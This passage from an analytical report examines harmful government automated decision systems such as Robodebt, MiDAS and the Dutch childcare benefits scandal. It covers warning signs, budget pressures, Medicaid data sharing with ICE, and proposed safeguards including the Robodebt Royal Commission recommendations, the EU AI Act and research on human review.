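| Dutch childcare benefits | Helping parents pay for childcare | Anger over fraud, and checks that had to pay for themselves | A small gap in the records cost the whole benefit | A legal rule, plus a machine-learning risk model | The parent | Court dropped the rule in 2019, and the state is compensating parents |
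| MiDAS | Paying benefits and checking claims | An agency in debt, criticised for not collecting penalties | Silence counted as fraud, with no staff review | Fixed rules | The claimant | Agency switched off automated findings in 2015 and settled in 2022 |
| Arkansas home care | Deciding who was eligible | A federal demand for an "objective tool"; role of cost unclear | Nurses lost the power to set hours | Fixed rules | The disabled person, on appeal | Court barred it in 2018, and the state replaced it in 2019 |
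| Idaho care budgets | Setting each person's budget | Limits on care spending | Staff stopped reconsidering budgets | A fixed statistical formula | The disabled person, on appeal | Court ruled against it in 2016; the replacement is unfinished |
| nH Predict | Planning recovery after hospital | An insurer's profit | Estimates became end dates for payment | A prediction tool of undisclosed type | The patient, on appeal | Lawsuit continues |
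| Australian aged care tool | Assessing need consistently | Limited funds and a long queue | Assessors lost the override | Fixed rules and regression equations | The older person, on review | Still in use, with a review due in 2027 |
| Smart Check | Fewer and fairer investigations | A forecast saving that nobody had budgeted for | None | A machine-learning model | City investigators | City dropped it in 2023 |

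In five of the eight cases (Robodebt, MiDAS, Arkansas, Idaho and Australian aged care), the institution removed a step at which staff could have disagreed with the program. Machine learning had a confirmed role in only two of the eight.

In every case except Amsterdam's, the person affected was also largely responsible for getting a mistake corrected. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a survey of cancelled government systems, notes that both Robodebt and MiDAS reversed the burden of proof. The care cases are milder, since nobody accused the patients of anything, but patients who didn't challenge a mistake still went without care they should have had.

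### Six warning signs

Each of these signs appeared in at least two cases, and the dates show when somebody could have noticed it.

| Warning sign | One case | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| Savings counted before testing | Robodebt, January 2015, before that year's pilots | Dutch benefit checks, summer 2013, before the new teams started work |
| Legal advice missing, unfinished or not passed on | Robodebt, December 2014, and again with the draft of August 2018 | Dutch childcare benefits, March 2017, when managers did not tell the junior minister that a legal expert favoured compensation |
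| Silence treated as guilt | MiDAS, October 2013, when it was launched | Robodebt, 2015, when only about 40 percent of people in the pilots made contact |
| Removal of an override | Arkansas, January 2016 | Australian aged care, October 2025 |
| Income from penalties | MiDAS, October 2013, with penalties of up to four times the overpayment | Robodebt, December 2016, when welfare groups objected to the added penalties |
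| Successful appeals that change nothing | Robodebt, from March 2017 | Arkansas, November 2016, when a win in court solved only some clients' problems |

Some of these signs were visible only to insiders. Anyone could read Robodebt's expected savings in the May 2015 budget, but only officials knew about the legal advice, and the tribunal that kept ruling against averaging did not publish those decisions.

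Most of the signs also appear in harmless systems. Any project that competes for money needs a savings forecast, and Amsterdam had one for Smart Check. A forecast is more worrying once a government has put it in the budget without testing it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote of the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings, and the department had the records needed for a simple check of them. In The Conversation, a researcher who had written a report for the Royal Commission used those records to see how steadily people on benefits earned their income. Depending on the benefit, 90 to 95 percent of those with earnings had uneven earnings, so averaging was unsuitable for nearly all of them.

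Unfinished legal advice is also common, since lawyers produce many drafts that officials never need. It matters when an agency continues a practice that lawyers have called unlawful in a draft.

It can be reasonable for an agency to make a decision when someone doesn't reply. Many tax offices estimate a bill for someone who files no return, then replace the estimate when the return arrives. But that person has failed to do something the law clearly required, whereas most people affected by Robodebt had already reported their income once. Michigan went further and treated a failure to reply as proof of what someone had intended a year or more earlier.

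A pension that starts on a particular birthday needs no override, because a date of birth leaves little to judge. An override matters more when a program estimates something it cannot measure directly, such as how much help a person with dementia needs. Income from penalties is also ordinary, as with parking fines. It is a stronger warning sign if the agency can impose the penalty without first proving the offence, or if the penalty exceeds the amount originally at stake.

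Successful appeals are hard to interpret because many succeed on new evidence, which suggests that the appeal system works. The warning sign is a series of rulings on the same point of law that the agency neither follows in other cases nor challenges in a higher court, as happened with averaging. Of the six signs, this one and treating silence as guilt seem the least likely to appear in a harmless system.

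A warning sign is more informative when it is rare among harmless systems. Suppose, as an invented example, that one system in 20 goes badly wrong and that a sign appears in 90 percent of those systems. If the sign also appears in half of the harmless systems, seeing it raises the chance of serious trouble from 5 percent to only about 9 percent. If it appears in just 5 percent of the harmless systems, the chance rises to about 49 percent, and there are a tenth as many false alarms. Nobody knows the real percentages, because researchers have mostly looked for these signs after something went wrong.

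### Were budgets the cause?

Nearly all of these institutions had a reason to save money, but so do most public agencies and all insurers. That motive alone cannot explain why one system harmed people and another did not. The cases suggest four other explanations: suspicion of claimants, harsh law, poor engineering and profit.

Suspicion is the hardest to separate from budgets, because governments often used one to justify the other. An article in The Conversation lists both among the deeper causes of Robodebt. Political parties were strongly committed to reducing deficits, social security made up about 35 percent of Commonwealth spending, and politicians and the public judged recipients by how deserving they seemed. This encouraged the government to present a plan to cut the deficit as a plan to protect the integrity of the welfare system. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces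 the Royal Commission's statement that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Redden and colleagues quote Philip Alston, a former United Nations expert on extreme poverty, who has argued that screening every benefit applicant for wrongdoing turns the presumption of innocence "on its head".

Suspicion cannot explain the care cases, however, because disabled people in Arkansas lost hours of care even though nobody thought they were cheating. All the enforcement cases here involved people claiming money, most of them of working age, while all the rationing cases involved older or disabled people who needed care. One possible reason is that suspicion affects the form the pressure takes, so that governments accuse unpopular groups and quietly limit what they give to popular ones. A more practical reason is that an agency can demand a cash payment back years later, but can save on a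 bath or a night in a nursing home only by refusing it beforehand.

Harsh law explains much of the damage in the Netherlands. The court's all-or-nothing reading of the law turned small gaps in paperwork into enormous debts, and officials at the agency that would have collected the money tried to soften that reading. Michigan's penalties were also set by statute. Harsh laws can make a system much more damaging, but Robodebt went ahead in Australia even though the law favoured recipients, because the government ignored it.

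Poor engineering was common, as with Idaho's discarded records and the diabetes fault in Arkansas. It can explain how such errors got into a system, but not why officials left them there. DHS knew before the launch that averaging and manual calculation rarely gave the same debt, and Idaho officials knew their formula needed recalibrating.

The insurers clearly had a profit motive, but it doesn't explain the differences between them. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose steeply, while the rate at Humana, which used the same contractor, fell slightly. Something more specific than the wish to make money must have changed at UnitedHealthcare.

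The best evidence for the budget explanation is from occasions when an institution knew of a less harmful option and decided against it for financial reasons. According to the DSS manager Andrew Whitecross, DHS turned down narrower uses of averaging in January 2015 because they would not reach A$1.2 billion. In 2018, managers at the Dutch Benefits Service took staff off objections to meet its financial target. In 2022, the insurer CVS gave low priority to a plan for fewer authorisations because it would lose too much in savings. The evidence is one witness's account and two sets of internal records, from very different organisations. Together they suggest that financial pressure has the most influence when someone proposes a safeguard that would cost money.

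The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry described a slower process. The Dutch government cut the budgets of the agencies that ran social security, believing this would do no harm, and left them to decide where to cut. Service got worse, and the agencies turned to business cases. The inquiry did not try to rank this cause against the others it found. In Australia, the Royal Commission's preface, which Tasmanian Times reprints, puts more weight on money, referring to the lengths to which officials went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

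For Arkansas and Australia's aged care tool, no document made public so far shows an official rejecting a safeguard because of its cost. Michigan's agency did reject protections, but its reasons are not on record.

### Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

An American case shows that an institution can repurpose data without any pressure to save money. From at least 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement's (ICE) policy was not to use health programme data to find people to deport. CMS, which oversees Medicaid as well as Medicare, told patients that it used their personal information only to run its programmes. In June 2025 CMS began giving ICE data about Medicaid patients. An agreement signed that July gave ICE direct access to databases with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department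 of Health and Human Services*.

The pressure was political. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the wider shift to executive orders that made immigration enforcement a higher priority. The change may even cost the health system money. State officials and healthcare providers testified that frightened immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding preventive and emergency care, which left hospitals and states with unpaid bills. The plaintiffs presented this evidence, but Chhabria found it strong enough to show that the states were likely to suffer irreparable harm.

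This was repurposing but hardly function creep, because it was sudden. Chhabria called it a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". At least at first, it did not involve an algorithm, since CMS handed over records it already had. Most of the six warning signs were absent, as there was no savings figure, no penalty and no override to remove. The nearest match is the sign about legal advice, because the agencies had not worked out their reasons, or considered whether ICE needed so much data, before changing a policy that millions of people relied on.

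On 12 August 2025 Chhabria temporarily barred the government from using data from the states that had sued. He did not think sharing the data was unlawful in itself, and several federal statutes appear to permit or even require it. The agencies then wrote down their reasons for sharing it. On 29 December Chhabria, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued a second order that accepted part of their case, though he called the documents "hardly masterpieces". For the 22 states then involved, he let CMS share only the citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of immigrants living in the country unlawfully. CMS may not share any of this if it cannot separate it from data about citizens, permanent residents or people's health. The order put no limits on data from the other 28 states (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

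The government broke these limits within weeks. In January 2026 CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and another file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data company whose app shows ICE agents the addresses of people who may be subject to deportation. Palantir says it has since deleted the file.

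Sharing data is harder to reverse than changing a threshold, because other people may have copied the file. On 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until Chhabria clarified his order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). He paused the sharing in late May. That summer CMS mistakenly sent ICE the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE then discovered that half a dozen of its users still had the January copy, and one of its officials admitted that it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version.

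In the latest ruling, on 3 September 2026, Chhabria decided that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The government had wanted data on most immigrants without permanent status. Chhabria was sceptical about including people with Temporary Protected Status or those covered by Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that defers deportation for people brought to the country as children. He told the two sides to agree on how far the order should reach, Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports. It is unclear whether the pause from May has ended. The December order is a preliminary injunction, so it lasts at most until the case is over, and the agencies can also replace it by issuing a clearer policy.

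In a separate challenge to a broader plan, a federal judge in New York refused to stop the US health department from sharing aid recipients' information with other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

### Using the same records to find unpaid benefits

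Medicaid records can also help the people they describe. *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, reports a test of this in Pennsylvania. The researchers compared the state's Medicaid and food assistance lists and found about 30,000 people aged 60 and over who were on Medicaid but not receiving food assistance. Most were probably entitled to both. The researchers randomly divided them into groups. One group heard nothing, another received a letter saying they were likely to qualify, and a third received the letter and an offer of help with the application.

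After nine months, 6 percent of the first group had enrolled in food assistance, compared with 11 percent of those who got only the letter and 18 percent of those who were also offered help. For every 10,000 people, the letter with help brought in about 1,200 who would otherwise have gone without. These people were somewhat less needy than those who enrolled by themselves, so a match like this does not necessarily reach the worst off. Its mistakes do little harm, because someone who does not qualify only receives an unnecessary letter or wastes some time on an application.

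Budgets help explain why agencies match data to look for overpayments more often than for underpayments. In the worked example near the beginning, an agency that counted only its own money gained *pR* − *c* from pursuing a case. If it looks for people it has underpaid, and each is owed a benefit *B*, it loses *pB* + *c* per case. Such an agency would never send the letter, and a more accurate match would only increase its loss. In Pennsylvania this obstacle was much smaller, because the federal government paid for the food benefits and the state covered only part of the administrative costs.

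The matching works in much the same way whether the aim is to provide services or to enforce rules. A later administration could use the list for enforcement, as it could with Los Angeles County's homelessness model.

### What researchers have not counted

Comparing many public algorithms would test these ideas better than comparing eight. The survey by Redden and colleagues, one of the largest attempts, covers 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, including 12 for detecting fraud in welfare and benefits. The researchers found the systems by asking experts and searching news stories and official documents, mostly in 2020.

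Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many on facial recognition. Of the other 43, governments cancelled 31 only after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. Amsterdam's early exit was unusual by these figures, but agencies rarely announce that they have dropped an idea during development, so the survey probably missed many such cases.

The survey also counted the factors that led to each cancellation, and often there were several. Officials' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Among the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge. This fits Robodebt and MiDAS, which outsiders had to challenge repeatedly. Redden and colleagues describe spending cuts as part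 of the background to agencies' adoption of such systems, but they didn't record how much financial pressure there was in each case.

Their survey has the same weakness as the cases told here. It includes only systems that somebody gave up or limited, and researchers chose most of these cases because they had failed. If a hundred agencies put untested savings into their budgets and three of them caused a scandal, a study of only those three would find that warning sign every time. The six signs above also come from the cases they are meant to explain, so we should expect them to fit.

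Inquiries add hindsight bias. A royal commission or parliamentary committee starts with a known disaster and works backwards, and a warning email is much easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Inquiries also differ in what evidence they can obtain. The evidence about budgets is strongest for Robodebt, where the Royal Commission could demand documents and question ministers. It is weaker for Australian aged care, where the department withheld much of its internal discussion, and for UnitedHealth, which is still handing over documents in court. Some of the apparent difference in how much budgets mattered may only reflect how much evidence investigators could obtain.

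The most useful comparison would be with systems that came under pressure and did not change, but there are few good accounts of them. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to review its trial of PRECOBS, a program for predicting crime, and then decided not to adopt it. New Zealand gave up a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. But these projects were also cancelled, and much less has been written about benefits offices that were told to save money, kept their reviewers and went on paying people correctly, because nobody had a reason to investigate them.

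A fairer test would start with every automated system a government launches in a given year, record which warning signs each shows at the start, and check several years later which had harmed people. It would need a complete list of those systems, which most of the governments Redden and colleagues studied did not publish at the time of the research.

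## Safeguards: what was recommended, adopted and tested

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations in 2023. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted 56 of them, some only in principle. It rejected the remaining one, which would have repealed the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The list is a useful guide to safeguards because it covers a scheme from budget proposal to debt collection. Lawmakers in Europe and Michigan have tried several of the same ideas.

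### Before ministers approve a scheme

Six recommendations concern what departments must disclose when they propose a measure for the budget. The table compares each one with the proposal that DHS prepared in early 2015.

| | What it requires | What it would have meant in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 | A statement of whether the plan needs a new law to be lawful, separate from any law to authorise the spending | Officials would have had less excuse for confusing advice about spending with advice about the debts |
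| 15.2 | Any legal advice on that question, attached to the proposal | Ministers and other departments would have received the DSS advice of December 2014 |
| 15.3 | Whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees | DHS would have had to admit that the solicitor had not |
| 15.4 | Checklist wording that shows who advised on which legal risk | "No legislation required" would have needed a named adviser |
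| 15.5 | A record of the assumptions and data behind the savings | DHS would have had to justify expecting nearly A$1,400 from each mismatch |
| 15.6 | The same record, given to the Department of Finance | Finance could have asked why the saving barely fell when DHS said it had changed the method |

The government accepted five of the six recommendations outright. It accepted 15.2 only in principle, because it thought "clear, concise and succinct summaries" would help ministers more than copies of whole legal opinions. This is understandable, since one portfolio can send a committee 51 proposals. But the department asking for the money may also write the summary, and DHS had already deleted averaging from its description of the plan. The December 2014 advice was about averaging, so attaching it would have shown ministers the method DHS had deleted.

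None of the six requires a department to ask for legal advice. DHS had no legal advice of its own until 2017, and a department that did not ask for advice would have none to attach. An official willing to mislead Cabinet could also still have ticked "no" on the checklist, although the false statement would have been more specific and easier to trace.

Two further recommendations deal with advice that stays in draft, as the Clayton Utz advice did in 2018. They give a department three months to have a draft finalised or record why it does not need a final version. Clayton Utz sent its draft on 14 August, so DSS would have had to do one or the other by mid-November, a year before the government stopped relying on averaging.

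These safeguards are Cabinet procedures and departmental directions, which a later government could drop without Parliament's approval. Cabinet papers remain confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether departments follow the rules. The main evidence that these safeguards would work is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's opinion that competent advice before the Cabinet decision would very likely have stopped Robodebt.

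### Before the first real case

A law that permits automation can be too broad to limit how it is used. Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the head of the department use computer programs for any decision that officials may make under that law. In January 2026, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, counted 64 statutes with provisions on automated decisions. Robodebt was unlawful despite such a provision, because income averaging could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

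New bills now get closer scrutiny. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets a computer program make discretionary decisions, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts, and whether fixed criteria would replace a judgement on the merits of each case. This scrutiny does not change statutes already in force.

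The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

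The exemption is poorly suited to repurposing, which often doesn't change the design. A benefits agency could start treating silence as an admission, or pass a model's scores to another inspectorate, and argue that it had not changed the design.

The Act also applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes programs that merely carry out rules written by people. The Dutch tax administration's risk-scoring model and Smart Check would therefore count as AI systems, while Robodebt and MiDAS probably would not. European data protection law fills part of this gap by restricting fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, whatever technology is used, although national laws can allow exceptions. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can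 itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction may therefore still apply when an agency has an employee pass on a program's result.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The text, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* reproduces, asks them to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, and its intended purpose
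- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what harm those people could suffer
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

The body must notify a supervisory authority of the results, and must update the information if it considers that any has changed. Had this been law in 2018, the Dutch Benefits Service would arguably have had to revise its assessment before supplying risk indicators to SyRI. But the service would have judged for itself whether anything had changed, and would not have needed approval for the new use. The duty does not yet apply, because it is in the part of the Act that the EU has postponed, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page.

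The Netherlands started earlier, with voluntary tools for agencies. In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University wrote a human rights impact assessment for algorithms on behalf of the interior ministry, and in December 2022 the government opened a national algorithm register. A register lets journalists and councillors find out that a system exists, though the agency writes its own entry. There is little evidence that either tool has stopped a harmful system. Amsterdam registered Smart Check and had experts review it, but dropped it only after the pilot.

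Bias tests need data that agencies are often forbidden to hold. The EU's July 2026 amendments let organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Organisations must limit the data's reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions matter because data collected for a bias test could also be used to single people out, and the Dutch tax administration has kept Dutch citizens' second nationalities without a legal basis.

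The best evidence on launch safeguards is about trials, and it suggests that a trial's design matters a great deal. Amsterdam's corrected model did well in tests on past applications but badly on new ones. An agency can learn more, at less risk to applicants, by running a program on new cases alongside its staff without acting on the program's results, as Taylor Fry suggested for aged care in Australia.

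### Notice, reasons and published rules

From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies must include information in their privacy policies about decisions that affect people's rights or interests and that a program makes entirely or to a substantial extent. Parliament passed the law requiring this in 2024 (Attorney-General's Department, 2026). A privacy policy can reveal that an agency automates a kind of decision, but it does not tell someone why they owe money. In 2023, the government also promised to let people request meaningful information about how such decisions are made.

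Agencies had disclosed very little before this duty began. In October 2025 the OAIC searched the websites of 23 agencies that are legally allowed to automate decisions. Four stated that they did so, nine mentioned the subject without confirming it, and ten did not mention it. None had published guidelines or a policy. The reviewers did not question the agencies, some of which may never have used their power to automate. They found outside evidence of automation for only two agencies that disclosed nothing. Four of the six agencies known to automate decisions had therefore disclosed it, but the reviewers could not count agencies whose automation had left no public trace.

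Under Recommendation 17.1, agencies should also make their "business rules and algorithms" available to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department, which is developing Australia's planned rules on automated decisions, warned in May 2026 that publishing technical details could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud. Fraud is a reasonable concern for a risk-scoring model, because people who know what raises their score may try to avoid it, but much less so for a formula that calculates what someone is owed. If DHS had published Robodebt's rules, fraudsters would have gained little, but welfare lawyers could have seen that the program averaged people's income when they did not reply.

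### Review before recovery

Under recommendation 18.1, Services Australia should not start or continue recovering a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. The government accepted the recommendation and promised to improve its practice "within the underpinning legal framework", so the protection depends on what other statutes permit.

Recommendation 18.2 would restore a six-year limit on court action to recover social security debts. Parliament removed the limit through the Budget Savings (Omnibus) Act in 2016, the year Robodebt went fully online. Without a limit, the government can pursue debts from periods for which almost nobody still has payslips. The government accepted the recommendation only in principle and promised to consider options for changing the law.

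In December 2017 Michigan passed laws requiring an employee to examine the facts and independently conclude that someone acted intentionally before the unemployment agency can find fraud. The laws also cut the penalty for a first offence from as much as four times the overpayment to an amount equal to it. A first-time offender who was overpaid $1,000 now owes $2,000 in repayment and penalty, down from as much as $5,000. The smaller penalty also reduces what the agency stands to gain from a false accusation. The agency does not seem to have published an error rate for its fraud findings since then, so it is hard to say how much the review has helped.

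Recent Dutch reforms have focused on the rules that create debts. Under changes to the welfare law that began to take effect in January 2026, recipients can accept up to €1,200 a year in gifts without losing benefits. In 2025, the government planned to pay childcare providers directly from 2029, which would end the advances that parents later had to return. Both reforms, though not written for algorithms, limit the damage that a risk-scoring model can do, because the people it flags have less to lose.

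### Do reviewers correct the program?

Many of these safeguards depend on a person who can disagree with the program. The AI Act, for example, will require that staff overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. Research findings are mixed on whether staff override such systems in the right cases.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either kind of advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Benefits staff with a savings target might behave similarly.

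A second study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined real bail decisions in a randomised trial at a court in Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk assessment and a bail recommendation in some cases but not in others. The study found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the risk score alone would have made decisions less accurate.

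A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided the most direct test of whether staff notice an algorithm's mistakes. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores they saw. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with other records.

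It is also unclear whether people trust computers too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

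In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them helped when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and hurt when the AI was more accurate.

Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong results but wrongly changes a share *f* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. The table uses an invented reviewer who catches half of the program's mistakes and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct results.

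| Share of results the program gets wrong | Mistakes per 1,000 cases before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 73 |
| 10% | 100 | 95 |
| 30% | 300 | 185 |
| 85% | 850 | 433 |

Adding this reviewer makes a good program slightly worse and a terrible one much better. The last row uses the share of fraud findings that Michigan eventually reversed among the cases MiDAS decided without staff. At that level, almost any real review would have helped. But the table treats all mistakes as equally serious. If wrongly accusing someone is much worse than missing an overpayment, having a person check the accusations can be worthwhile even when the program is fairly accurate.

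Reviewers added almost nothing in Australia and Michigan because the rules did not allow them to reach a different answer, so *d* was close to zero in both cases. Michigan's staff had to follow the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they reached the same results. From 2017, Robodebt's staff took a manual step before the program averaged anyone's income, but averaging was still the approved method. The Allegheny workers did better because they had separate information and the authority to act on it.

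A statute can give reviewers that authority more easily than it can give them time. An agency that needs to save money can keep its reviewers, as the law requires, and double their caseloads. Agencies that rely on human review should therefore publish how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result. If a reviewer never changes a result, the program may be excellent, but the agency would need to recheck some of the cases the reviewer approved to find out whether it is.

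### Audits, reversed decisions and the duty to stop

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and technical workings. The government accepted it by promising to consider the idea. For now, federal automated systems mostly get outside scrutiny after complaints begin, as with the Ombudsman's 2026 aged care investigation.

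The Royal Commission also recommended that DSS and Services Australia identify tribunal decisions that raised significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. In October 2024 Australia replaced its appeals tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The same reform brought back the Administrative Review Council, which looks for problems across government decision-making. Had the publication rule applied in March 2017, Terry Carney's ruling that month should have been available to everyone else with an averaged debt. Publication would have made it harder for DHS to keep losing the same argument unnoticed, though it would not have forced the department to follow the ruling.

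To learn about people who never appealed, an agency also has to recheck a random sample of cases. Suppose it rechecks 200 of 10,000 decisions and finds 20 mistakes. The true error rate is then probably between 6 and 14 percent. If each recheck costs 50, as in the earlier example, the total is 10,000, or 1 for each decision the agency made. A sample this small will not reveal a fault that affects only a few people, such as the diabetes fault in Arkansas's software, but it would quickly have exposed a program that was wrong most of the time, if the reviewers were free to question its rules.

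None of the 57 recommendations sets a point at which an agency must switch a system off, but Australian officials have sometimes suspended automated penalties anyway. The targeted compliance framework penalises people on benefits who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. In 2024 the employment department began suspending some of the framework's harshest penalties because computer systems were faulty and the policy had not been applied correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that these penalties would resume the following week, after computer changes and with better guidance and training for staff.

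Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions. They might be wrong about the repairs, but they had no independent assessment of them, because the department that ran the system also decided when it was safe to restart. A duty to stop would be stronger if an outside body had to confirm that the fault was fixed before a restart.

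### Australia's unfinished law

Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and in November 2023 the government committed to developing one. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, and in August 2025 it published a summary of the responses, the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In May 2026 the department was still using those responses to develop the framework.

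On 20 July 2026 (date from Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026), ministers announced a list of priorities for AI safety. One is to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies (Australian Government, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). This essentially repeated the promise of 2023, without a draft bill or a deadline. On 31 August the government released draft privacy legislation (Australian Government, *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age*, 2026). It includes a "fair and reasonable" test meant to stop organisations using personal information for purposes people would never expect. The test would be relevant to function creep, but the announcement presents it as a limit on companies.

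The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the private member's bill on automated decisions on 7 September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argues that the government has been fixing one system at a time, usually after a public outcry. Her example is the government's concession on overrides in aged care, which covers only "clearly incorrect" results and does not extend to other services.

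Her bill contains most of the safeguards discussed here. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally ban the automation of discretionary judgements and require agencies to assess the risks before automating anything the bill covers. People would get notice and a meaningful explanation, and staff would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman powers of review and audit. It reached its second reading in the House of Representatives on the day she introduced it and had not been put to a recorded vote. Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

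Australia still has not adopted a general law on automated decisions, more than three years after the Royal Commission reported. Its agencies work under 64 separate statutes, and the new publication duty is the first part of the reforms to bind every agency.

### Speed and fraud

One objection to these safeguards is that they slow down payments and let fraud through. Michigan's pandemic backlog of about 800,000 fraud investigations partly supports this. If an employee has to read every suspicious claim, honest people in the backlog wait longer for money they need for rent.

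How much delay a safeguard causes depends on which decisions it covers. The Attorney-General's Department said during its public consultation that most federal automation applies fairly simple rules, such as a payment formula. Having people recheck every such calculation would delay millions of payments and, as the table above suggests, might add mistakes. An agency can instead let the program approve and pay claims, and require a person only for refusals, debts and penalties. Medicare's WISeR pilot already requires a clinician to review every refusal but not every approval.

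Pausing recovery during a dispute delays money owed to the agency but no benefit payments, and some debtors will dispute a debt just to gain time. Suppose the agency is owed 1,000 and values money a year from now at 5 percent less than money today. A one-year pause then costs it about 50. If the pause prevents 500 worth of harm from early collection to someone who owes nothing, it is worthwhile unless more than about 91 percent of disputed debts are correct. If a tenth of genuine debts also become impossible to collect during the year, the cost rises to about 145 and the break-even point falls to about 78 percent. An agency with accurate debts might reasonably ask for repayment during the dispute, but neither Robodebt nor MiDAS came near that level of accuracy.

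Human review can also cost much less than the mistakes it prevents. If an examiner had spent an hour on each of the 62,784 fraud cases that Michigan later reviewed, at an assumed $50 an hour, the work would have cost about $3.1 million. The 2022 settlement alone cost $20 million. But the agency would have had to pay for the examiners from its budget at the time, while the settlement came years later.

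Safeguards reduce how much agencies recover from real overpayments. Before Robodebt, DHS had enough staff to review only a fraction of the mismatches it found, and some of the people it didn't review must have owed money. But the fraud gang that claimed Dutch benefits with false addresses would have gained little from a right to submit payslips or a pause while it disputed a debt, because using either would have meant dealing with investigators. Checking addresses and identities before the first payment would have done more to stop the gang, without requiring anyone to treat a missing signature as fraud.
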